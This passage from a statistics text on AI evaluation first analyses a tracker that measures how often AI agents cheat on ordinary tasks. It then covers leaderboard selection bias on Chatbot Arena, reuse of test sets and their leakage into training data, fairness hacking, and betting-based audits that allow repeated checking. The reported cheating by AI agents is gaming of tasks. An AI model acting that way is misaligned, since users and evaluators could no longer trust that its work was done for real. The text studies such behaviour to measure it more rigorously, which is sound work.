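| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4.3 | 9.7 |

(The true number of runs must be higher for some scenarios, or Gray Swan must have dropped some runs, because 125 equally weighted runs can only produce multiples of 0.8%, and 4.1% is not one.)

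The sampling unit depends on the claim. For a claim about these 25 scenarios, the unit is the run, and the only uncertainty is whether another set of runs would give similar rates. For a claim about ordinary tasks in general, which is how the tracker describes the benchmark, the unit is the scenario, and more runs of each scenario add little, as with the five answers per question. If agents behave alike within an environment, the auditor should sum contributions by environment, which leaves only 11 independent units.

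The big gaps remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 62 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The difference would be most variable if the two models never cheated in the same scenario, and even then its standard error would be about 10 points. In that worst case, the gap is 6.2 standard errors, and Astra's gap to Grok 4.7 is 4.9. The Bonferroni critical value for all 190 pairs of models is about 4.3, using a t distribution with 24 degrees of freedom. So, if scenarios are independent, the published figures support the claim that Astra cheats less than either model on tasks of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash also exceeds the critical value, at 5.2 standard errors. Its lead over Grok 4.7 is only 4.1 in the worst case, but probably exceeds the critical value in practice, since both models are likely to cheat in some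 of the same scenarios.

The order among the leaders is much less certain. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by 3.3 points, and Fable and Gemini 4 Neon differ by 3.9, so replacing a single scenario could remove either gap. Both gaps are less than one standard error in the worst case. They could still persist if the same 25 scenarios were run again. If Fable's rate comes from one scenario in which it cheats every time, its gap to Astra on those 25 scenarios is real and repeatable. If its cheating is scattered at random over 125 runs, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors.

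Reports of the tracker emphasised that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes the two companies' newest models as "far less likely to cheat". That fairly describes their lead over the worst models, but the published rates don't establish it for some rivals, including Gemini 4 Neon. The top seven places are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all seven models faced the same 25 scenarios and models from one company probably share habits.

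With so few scenarios, a valid method will often find nothing. Arawjo compared eight prompts on samples of 20 items. Even after a multiplicity correction, bootstrap intervals failed to contain at least one of the 28 true pairwise differences in about 90% of samples. A more conservative interval for paired yes-or-no data failed in only 0.6% of samples, but it could rule out the worst prompt in only 3%. With 80 items, it could rule out the worst prompt in 97% of samples.

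The scenarios are not a random sample either, because Gray Swan's researchers write them. Even with a random sample, a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The family of 190 pairs also grows as companies release models and the tracker adds them, and a reader who checks the tracker repeatedly would need confidence intervals that remain valid under repeated checks. Publishing each model's rate in each scenario, a table of 500 numbers, would let readers replace the worst-case standard errors with paired ones. It would also show whether the leaders differ across many scenarios or in only one, without revealing the tasks that Gray Swan keeps private.

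## Chatbot Arena and reused test sets: when results decide what is tested next

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of the answers from two anonymous language models. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes and found that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model there but published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model made public after 27 private tests appeared in second place. Several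 of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

### The best of 27 equally good variants

If all 27 variants are equally good, their scores differ only through random error, and the developer publishes the highest. The largest of 27 independent normal errors averages 2.0 standard errors, so the published score is, on average, too high by that much. The last column of the table shows how often the published variant would look significantly better than an equally good rival in a one-sided test at the 5% level that treats the rival's score as known.

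| Equally good variants | Expected overstatement (standard errors) | Chance of a false claim to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 75% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 92% |

If the developer disclosed all 27 tests, readers could correct for them by using the Bonferroni critical value of 2.90 instead of 1.645. Readers who see only the published score don't know which value to use.

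Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right, because the intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 17-point gap between identical models unremarkable. But a developer who publishes the better of two such scores exploits this noise and would overstate the model's strength by about 6 points on average.

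The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten variants. Arena objected that the simulation's variance was arbitrary and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

These figures seem to describe different situations. Eleven points is 2.25 times a standard error of about 5, so it fits 50 equally good variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, most of which would have to come from real differences in strength. In that case the developer finds a better variant as well as a luckier one. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each estimate has a standard error of *s*, then

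expected overstatement = (number of standard errors in the table) × *s*² / √(*s*² + τ²).

With 27 variants and a standard error of 5 points, the overstatement is 10 points if the variants are equally good and 4.5 points if τ is 10. In the second case, the chosen variant really is about 18 points stronger than the average one, which supports Arena's claim that private testing helps developers identify their best models.

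But "best" here means best liked by Chatbot Arena voters. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customised for human preference. In a separate post, Willison objects that Arena's first reply did not address the selection problem, which is that developers who can quietly withdraw low scores have an incentive to game the leaderboard.

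Arena's main defence is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the selection bias fades. How fast it fades depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. If Arena pools them with the new ones, an overstatement of 11 points based on 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes, and falls to 1 point only after 30,000. If only fresh votes count, the bias disappears at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, still lets all developers test multiple private variants. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive after release.

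Singh and colleagues asked Arena to go further by publishing every private result permanently and capping private testing, for example at three variants at a time. A cap of three would reduce the overstatement for equally good variants from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85, but a developer could still run one batch after another. Publishing every result would let readers correct for the overstatement themselves.

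### Why the critical value stops working

The shared critical value covers only a fixed family of comparisons. In adaptive evaluation, earlier results influence which comparisons come next, so the family differs from one sample to another. The 5% limit then has to cover both the comparisons the evaluator ran and those they would have run if the data had come out differently.

Suppose an auditor tests one cell at the 5% level, and tests a second, independent cell only if the first raises no alarm. If both null hypotheses are true, the chance of a false alarm is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. This is the procedure's error rate even when the auditor stops after one test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that correcting for many tests is easy if the whole set of tests is known and doesn't depend on the holdout (the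 data kept aside for checking). When an auditor uses results from the holdout to choose the next test, the set does depend on it.

Some choices made after seeing the results do not cause this problem. For example, reporting the worst cell of a declared family is valid, as in the AVERROES trial, because the critical value already covers every cell in the family.

Adding a metric is different because a second result that seems to confirm the first may largely repeat its chance error. Suppose the loan audit finds a high false positive rate among under-25s, and the auditor then decides to check precision too. If the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.68, as in the COMPAS example, and chance alone has pushed the first to 2.5, the second will average 1.7. It then has about a 53% probability of exceeding the ordinary critical value of 1.645, although nothing is wrong with the model.

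Redefining a subgroup or a threshold has a similar effect. An auditor who moves the age limit from 25 to 27 because the gap is widest there has in effect searched every limit they would have considered, even if they calculated the gap at only a few. The search is harmless if the auditor listed those limits beforehand and included each one in the family of tests.

Retesting a repaired model on the cases used to repair it is the hardest kind of reuse to correct for. In the extreme, a developer could add an exception for each of the 100 applicants under 25 whom the loan model wrongly flagged. The false positive rate in the audit data would fall from 25% to zero, but the rate among new applicants would hardly change. The audit would then wrongly clear the model, and there are far too many possible repairs to list and correct for.

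### Choosing among 50 thresholds

Suppose an evaluator declares 30 subgroups and 4 metrics for an audit, which makes 120 cells. With two-sided tests and a familywise error rate of 5%, Bonferroni's critical value is 3.53. If the evaluator also wants to choose among 50 possible score thresholds for flagging a case, the family grows to 6,000 cells and the critical value rises to 4.46.

This makes every confidence interval 26% wider, and the audit needs about 47% more cases to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given disparity. These increases are modest for 50 times as many options, and they grow slowly as more options are added. Even six million cells would need a critical value of only 5.76, although the normal approximation is unreliable that far into the tail unless the groups are very large.

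The maximum statistic lowers the critical value, as it did for the curve of treatment effects in the HIV trial. If each cell is an error rate that runs from 5% to 50% across the thresholds, a standard approximation gives about 4.2 instead of 4.46, even without using the correlations between groups or metrics.

The evaluator has to correct for all 50 thresholds even if they look at only three, because different results might have led them to the other 47. If they can't say what they would have considered, they can't compute a valid critical value from the declared list. They can still correct for some infinite collections, such as all age ranges, but only if they commit to the collection in advance.

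### How bad it can get

Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing a holdout set can give badly misleading results. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets and was larger in magnitude than one standard error in both.

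About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass this check by chance. A classifier that added up 500 of them scored over 63% on the holdout. This score follows from the chance correlation of about 0.015 between each passing variable and the holdout labels. Adding up 500 such variables gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise of √500, or about 22.4. The signal is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, which makes the classifier right about 63% of the time.

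With 10,000 holdout cases, that result is about 26 standard errors above 50%. It would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for a trillion tests. Checking each variable on the holdout let the holdout labels influence the classifier 10,000 times, even though it seemed like a precaution.

An attacker can inflate a test score without using any variables. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a participant in a prediction contest who submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. With 4,000 test labels and 400 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 57% on the test set, but 50% on any other cases. The gap between the two scores grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of labels.

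### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

Honest reuse of test sets has usually done less damage than these experiments show is possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost ten years of heavy use. They followed the original instructions for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

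They split each drop into three parts:

drop in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop that comes from fitting models to the old test set. The distribution gap is the part that arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error was at most about one point on the new ImageNet test, far too small to explain the drop.

Later models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models barely changed. If adaptivity were the main cause of the drop, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had more time to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images,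 so they attribute the drop to the distribution gap.

Prediction contests give similar evidence. During a contest, the company Kaggle ranks submissions publicly on one part of the test data, then uses another, private part for the final ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Rebecca Roelofs and others that found the public ranking predicted the final one very well. However, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several contests in which the public and private scores diverged.

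Blum and Hardt's explanation is that if researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, they learn little from each check and have little to overfit to.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared choosing the best of 30 random training settings by performance on separate validation data with choosing it by performance on the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between training runs.

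The models' ranking depended on which of them were tuned on the test set. When all of them were, only 2 of 40 changed rank, and the top model was always the same. When only one model at a time had this advantage, 18 of 40 overtook another model. Unequal access on Chatbot Arena creates the same problem. Fregonara and colleagues also caution that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, since it chooses each new setting without using the earlier scores.

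These studies offer an auditor only limited reassurance. They are mostly about rankings, which stay the same when every model shares the same bias. An audit compares each cell with a fixed tolerance, so a shared bias can change the result. If adaptive choices inflate a disparity by one standard error, a one-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 26% of the time.

### Reused language-model benchmarks

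Language-model developers can overfit in a way the ImageNet studies did not examine, because test questions may end up in the training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates the extreme case by training small models on public test sets, which raised their scores without a matching gain in general ability. A version of BART, a model from 2019, scored 92.0% on MMLU, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the public HELM leaderboard, scored 80.9%.

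Models also memorize test items outside experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested publicly available base models (models before their final training stages) on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. An auditor faces the same problem here as with the repaired model, except that the developer may not know that the model was trained on test items.

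Keeping the questions secret helps, but reported scores still reveal some information about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. For an entry that truly solves half of such tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The best of 10,000 independent entries of that strength would score, on average, about 19 points above its true rate. Real entries copy from each other and differ in strength, so selection alone probably inflated the top score by much less. This calculation leaves out what entrants could learn from earlier scores.

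### Fairness hacking

The evaluators discussed so far have mostly been careless or eager, but *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) considers one who wants a particular answer. In intra-metric hacking, the evaluator keeps one metric and adds or removes attributes such as age or marital status until the result suits them. In inter-metric hacking, the evaluator keeps the attribute and searches for a metric that gives the result they want.

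Their main example is a model that predicts how much medical care people use, which they check on 134 yes-or-no attributes. These are the gaps by race, in percentage points:

| Metric | Gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Bonferroni, 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

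All three gaps are significant without a correction, but only the gap in statistical parity (the share of people who get a given prediction) remains significant with one. (The paper's text names the error rate instead, which its own intervals contradict.)

Meding and Hagendorff recommend the correction as a protection against hacking, and it does protect against someone who searches 134 attributes for a damaging result. But they also note that a company may want a result that is not significant, and the correction can help it get one. If the audit had declared only race and these three metrics, the critical value would have been 2.39 and the interval for the error rate would have run from −10.9 to −1.9. Adding 133 other attributes to the family makes this disparity no longer significant. A reader should therefore ask why each comparison is in the family, as well as whether any are missing.

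No critical value can stop inter-metric hacking, because the metrics can give conflicting results even with unlimited data. Of 12 metrics for race, Meding and Hagendorff found that 4 indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people. They recommend that evaluators choose the metric in advance, justify the choice, and register the plan before analysing the data. They also recommend that evaluators who report several metrics but dismiss some explain why.

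### Freezing the plan: KAISEN

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) illustrate a frozen plan and its drawbacks in *KAISEN*, which presents a procedure for auditing models that predict medical risks. They tested the procedure on artificial patients, so they knew how the disparities had arisen. The data covered 16 diseases and 15 attributes such as income, insurance and sex.

The plan allows one confirmatory metric, the equalised-odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. For each attribute, Roy and colleagues take the pair of groups with the widest gap. They shuffle the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and count how often the shuffled gap is as wide as the real one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5% across all 240 combinations of disease and attribute. Everything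 else, including calibration (whether predicted risks match actual ones), is descriptive and can't trigger a formal alarm.

Roy and colleagues did not test the largest gaps in their audit. The equalised-odds difference for race and insurance combined averaged 70 points, more than for any single attribute. But their plan included tests only for single attributes, so they report this gap without claiming it as a finding. They explain that the smallest combined groups had 30 to 45 patients and that the plan had not set a minimum group size for testing them. Evaluators who expect to care about combined groups should set that minimum before looking at the results.

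A single metric for all tasks can also be wrong for some of them. Roy and colleagues argue that calibration matters most when predicting death in hospital, because doctors use the predicted probability itself to make decisions about care. Predicting these deaths is one of their 16 tasks, but the plan reports calibration for it only descriptively. They could have chosen a different confirmatory metric for that task in advance without adding tests to the family.

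A small audit can be uninformative even with a frozen plan. The age gap averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing this detection limit next to every result. Auditors can still explore beyond the plan if they label those findings as exploratory in the report.

### Splitting the data or collecting more

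In sample splitting, the evaluator explores one half of the data however they like, writes down a short list of comparisons, and tests only those on the other half. The list doesn't depend on the data used to test it, so the ordinary critical value is valid again, even if the evaluator can't explain how they chose the list.

Splitting the data reduces precision, because standard errors in each half are 1.41 times as large as in the full data. Suppose the evaluator tests five cells on the second half, where Bonferroni's critical value is 2.58. For an 80% chance of confirmation, a disparity has to be (2.58 + 0.84) × 1.41, or 4.8 full-data standard errors. Testing all 120 declared cells on the full data requires only 4.4, and testing all 6,000 requires 5.3. Splitting also misses any disparity that did not stand out in the first half. It is therefore a poor choice when the list of options is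 short, but becomes attractive when there are thousands of options or no list at all. The problem is worst for very small groups, since each half would contain only eight or nine of the 17 Native American women in New York's example.

Kaggle's final ranking works this way, but only because participants don't see their scores on the private part until the contest is over. Once an evaluator has seen results from the second half and wants to follow them up, that half can't serve as fresh test data either.

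Fresh data avoids the loss of precision, if the auditor can get it. Fregonara and colleagues found that the advantage from tuning on their CIFAR-10 test data did not carry over to an independent set of 2,000 images. But fresh data can make a useless repair look successful. If 120 independent cells all have the same true disparity, the one that looked worst in the first audit will look about 2.6 standard errors better on new cases even if the developer changes nothing. The auditor should therefore compare the old and repaired models on the same new cases. Checking repeatedly as new data arrives also requires intervals designed for repeated looks.

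### Limiting what the evaluator learns

If new cases are unavailable, the organiser can reuse the old ones more safely by revealing less about them. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this for leaderboards. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden test labels.
2. Compare it with the participant's best published error rate so far.
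3. If the new rate is lower by more than the step size, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Suppose a participant's first model has an error rate of 30.4%, and the Ladder publishes it as 30%. A second model with 29.6% is not a full point better, so the participant sees 30% again. A third with 28.3% is published as 28%. The participant learns nothing about small changes, which are the most likely to be due to luck.

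With a step of 1 point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and each history determines one next submission. Blum and Hardt count the histories and apply Bonferroni's argument to all the models that could occur in any of them. This set of models is very large but fixed, so the argument applies even though the participant adapts to the feedback.

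The Ladder's guarantee is weak for ordinary sample sizes. With 4,000 test cases and 1,000 submissions, the bound keeps the error of the published best score within about 22 points at 95% confidence, even with the most favourable step size. The corresponding bound for 1,000 models fixed in advance is 3.6 points. In practice, the Ladder does much better than this worst case. A version that sets the step to one standard error of the difference between two models resisted the attack with random submissions, and it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's on 1,785 real submissions.

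The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the required number of test cases grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. The Ladder also publishes only improvements, which suits a contest better than an audit, where the bad results matter most.

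Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, answers more general questions, such as how often a model makes a certain error. The evaluator can examine the training data freely but reaches the holdout only through the algorithm, which has a tolerance (say 4 points) and a budget. For each question, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Add a little random noise to the tolerance and check whether the two answers differ by more than that.
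3. If they don't, return the training answer.
4. If they do, return the holdout answer with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

When the two datasets agree, the evaluator learns only that they agree. The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the evaluator can't gradually tailor questions to the holdout. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting that had produced the 63% score.

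However, answers can be off by as much as the tolerance, which would hide many of the disparities an audit looks for. The formal guarantee also requires about 69 million holdout cases for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and errors within 5 points at 95% confidence. If the questions were fixed in advance, about 2,100 cases would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment with 10,000 cases.

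The same reasoning supports a much simpler rule for a repaired model. The auditor keeps the cases secret and tells the developer only "pass" or "fail" after each repair. A model passes if the upper confidence bound for every cell is below the tolerance. Before the first pass, the developer hears only "fail", so the audit data can't influence what the next repair looks like. The risk of a false pass in ten attempts is therefore no greater than with ten models fixed in advance. Testing each model at the 0.5% level, with a critical value of 2.58, keeps the chance of passing any unacceptable model to at most 5%, by Bonferroni's argument.

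The drawback is that the developer does not learn which group failed. If the auditor instead named one of the 120 cells after each failure, the next repair could take 120 forms, and the one after that 14,400. The critical value for three attempts would then rise from 2.13 to 4.50.

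## Continuously updated leaderboards: error control without a fixed end

Many leaderboards never have a final result, because new answers keep arriving and readers check the standings whenever they like. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured how repeated checking affects ordinary intervals. They simulated six equally accurate language models answering 2,000 questions and used Holm's procedure to compute an interval for each model's rank. When they checked the intervals once, at the end, 3–4% of runs contained an error, within the permitted 5%. When they checked 200 times during each run, the share of runs with at least one error rose to 30% for intervals based on an exact test and 51% for those using a normal approximation. Their own method, which allows unlimited checks, made an error in 1.6% of runs.

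### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Each look is another test of the same null hypothesis on a larger sample. If the null hypothesis is true, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 8% chance of a false alarm with two equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. The chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows, because the standardised estimate keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed critical value. In 1954 the statistician Frank Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

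Multiple marginal models can handle repeated looks if the auditor fixes the schedule in advance and treats each look as a comparison. The test statistics after 100 and 400 cases have a correlation of 0.5, the same as those for a group of 100 nested within a group of 400. For ten equally spaced looks, the shared critical value is about 2.56, compared with 2.81 for Bonferroni. However, this value doesn't cover an eleventh look, and leaderboard readers don't check results on a fixed schedule.

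### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Ramdas and colleagues describe an alternative in terms of gambling. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, one case at a time, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

In the loan audit, the null hypothesis is that the false positive rate for under-25s is at most 20%. Each time the auditor checks an under-25 who repaid, the bettor bets 6.25% of their wealth at odds of 4 to 1 that the model wrongly flagged this applicant. Their wealth grows by 25% after a false positive and shrinks by 6.25% otherwise.

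| Applicant | Wrongly flagged? | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | No | 0.9375 | 1.17 |
| 3 | No | 0.9375 | 1.10 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.25 | 1.37 |

If the true rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1. At lower rates it is below 1. Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. It starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whenever the bettor stops. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit:

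P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the bettor stops once their wealth reaches 20. Their expected wealth is then at least 20 times the chance of getting there. Since expected wealth can't exceed 1, that chance is at most 1/20. An auditor who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 can therefore check the wealth after every case and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

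Being able to check the results at any time makes the test slower to raise an alarm. After 400 applicants with 100 false positives, the bettor has 19.2 units, just short of an alarm, although the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.010. The bettor got this close only because the 6.25% stake happened to be the best possible one for a rate of 25%. A bettor who had prepared for a rate of 30% would have staked 12.5% each time and ended with 1.6 units.

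The bettor has to choose each stake before seeing the case. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) compare the best-fitting violation with the best-fitting acceptable disparity, and choose both after seeing the data. Their statistic is therefore not a bettor's wealth, and they don't claim an exact guarantee for their stopping thresholds. Their audits of models close to the tolerance often ended without a conclusion.

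Khosravi and Huo avoid choosing the stake in hindsight by splitting the starting money equally among five bettors, who always stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% or 50%. The combined wealth is still an e-process and is never less than a fifth of what the best of the five would have earned alone. However, the method may never confirm a very small lead, even with an endless stream of questions. For example, if two models disagree on 20% of questions and their accuracies differ by less than about 0.3 points, all five bettors lose money in the long run.

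### The first fairness audits by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, brought this approach to fairness audits. Their bettor compares one person from each of two groups at a time:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)].

Y₀ and Y₁ are the model's outputs for the two people, such as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and λ is the stake. The bettor adjusts λ after each pair, using only earlier results, and can bet in either direction.

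In experiments on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance, repeating a permutation test after each new batch without a correction produced false alarm rates that sometimes exceeded 50%. Halving the permitted error with each batch fixed this but made the test slow to detect real disparities. At a given false alarm rate, betting almost always detected disparities fastest.

To allow a tolerance of ε, Chugg and colleagues subtract it from the difference. Two bettors, one for each direction, split the permitted error equally, so the alarm threshold rises from 20 to 40. A gap 1 point above the tolerance takes about 25 times as many cases to detect as a gap 5 points above it. An auditor who uses this version should allow only positive stakes. The paper's range includes negative stakes, which bet that the gap is smaller than the tolerance. Such bets make money on an acceptable model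 and can raise a false alarm.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. To construct a 95% sequence, the auditor runs a separate bettor against each possible value and keeps the values whose bettors have never reached 20 times their starting money. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences to evaluators who want to stop as soon as an estimate is precise enough.

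These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For the average of normally distributed measurements, a standard confidence sequence extends at least 3.03 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's width therefore takes at least 2.4 times as many cases. The auditor can choose the sample size at which the sequence reaches its minimum of 3.03, and at ten times that size it extends 3.24 standard errors.

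*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that recovers some of this loss by choosing which questions to grade. A small language model predicts the larger model's errors, and the method favours questions where the prediction is likely to be wrong. It weights each result by the inverse of the question's selection probability, which keeps the bets fair. Half of the 5% error budget covers the betting, and the other half covers the difference between the question pool and the population it came from.

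In a simulated test, the intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same data to group the questions and to compute its interval. On MMLU, the new method typically needed 3,242 graded questions for an interval 5 points wide, 60% fewer than basic betting. The published savings are relative to other methods that let evaluators check results continuously. An evaluator who fixes the number of questions in advance needs at most 1,537 random questions for an ordinary interval 5 points wide.

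A Bayesian evaluator who wants to limit false alarms across repeated audits still needs to adjust for them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever rule ended the data collection, because they depend only on the data and the prior, but this is a different guarantee. With a flat prior, a 95% Bayesian interval for a normal average is the same as the ordinary interval, so it too will eventually exclude the true value if the evaluator keeps checking as data accumulate.

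### Combining bets on the same questions

A leaderboard needs a bettor for each claim that one model is better than another, so six models need 30 bettors. The bettor on "A is better than B" wins when only A answers correctly, loses when only B does, and otherwise keeps the same wealth. The bettors' results are dependent because all the models answer the same questions.

Multiplying dependent wealths is unsafe. Suppose two bettors make the same fair bet, which leaves each with either 2 units or nothing. The product of their wealths is 4 or 0, so its expected value is 2 even though the null hypothesis is true. The average is 2 or 0, with an expected value of 1. Averaging works under any dependence because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on correlations. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), averaging is also essentially the best method that treats all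 bettors alike and allows arbitrary dependence.

Khosravi and Huo apply this to whole rankings. They consider every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight. If A > B > C is the true order, the bettors on "B is better than A", "C is better than A" and "C is better than B" all bet against true null hypotheses, so their average wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method deletes an ordering when the average wealth for that ordering reaches 20, and it reports only claims that hold in every remaining ordering. All the reports are correct as long as the true ordering has not been deleted.

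With many models, the auditor can use a simpler rule that confirms only leads the full method would also confirm. The auditor confirms a lead when its bettor's wealth reaches 20 times the number of ordered pairs, which is 7,600 for 20 models. For any ordering in which the lead is false, the full method averages at most 380 wealths, including this one, so the average is at least 20.

| | Multiple marginal models | Averaged e-processes |
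|---|---|---|
| Correlations | Estimated from score contributions | Not needed |
| Guarantee | Approximate, for large samples | Exact at any sample size |
| Looks | One, or a schedule fixed in advance | Any number |
| Lead needed among nine models, in standard errors | 3.10 | At least 3.81 |

The last figure applies to the simple rule. In large samples, betting the best stake in hindsight on a lead of *z* standard errors yields a wealth of about exp(*z*²/2). The threshold for nine models is 72 × 20 = 1,440, so confirming the same lead takes at least 50% more questions than with multiple marginal models.

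Correlations still affect how fast the wealth grows. Khosravi and Huo simulated four kinds of dependence between models while keeping each model's accuracy fixed. The error rate for tied models stayed between 1.5% and 2.0%. But halfway through the evaluation, the method had confirmed 96% of the true leads when the models' answers were strongly correlated and 70% when they were independent. Correlation helps because shared difficulty makes the differences between models less noisy.

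### What the method confirmed on real leaderboards

Khosravi and Huo replayed published results for 395 models on six benchmarks, revealing the questions in 50 random orders. The table shows the share of true leads confirmed among the 20 highest-scoring models. The maximum-statistic column comes from a stepwise bootstrap. Of the methods they compared, this one is closest to multiple marginal models.

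| Benchmark | Questions | Betting, halfway | Maximum statistic, halfway | Betting, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 49% | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 49% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 22% | 96% |
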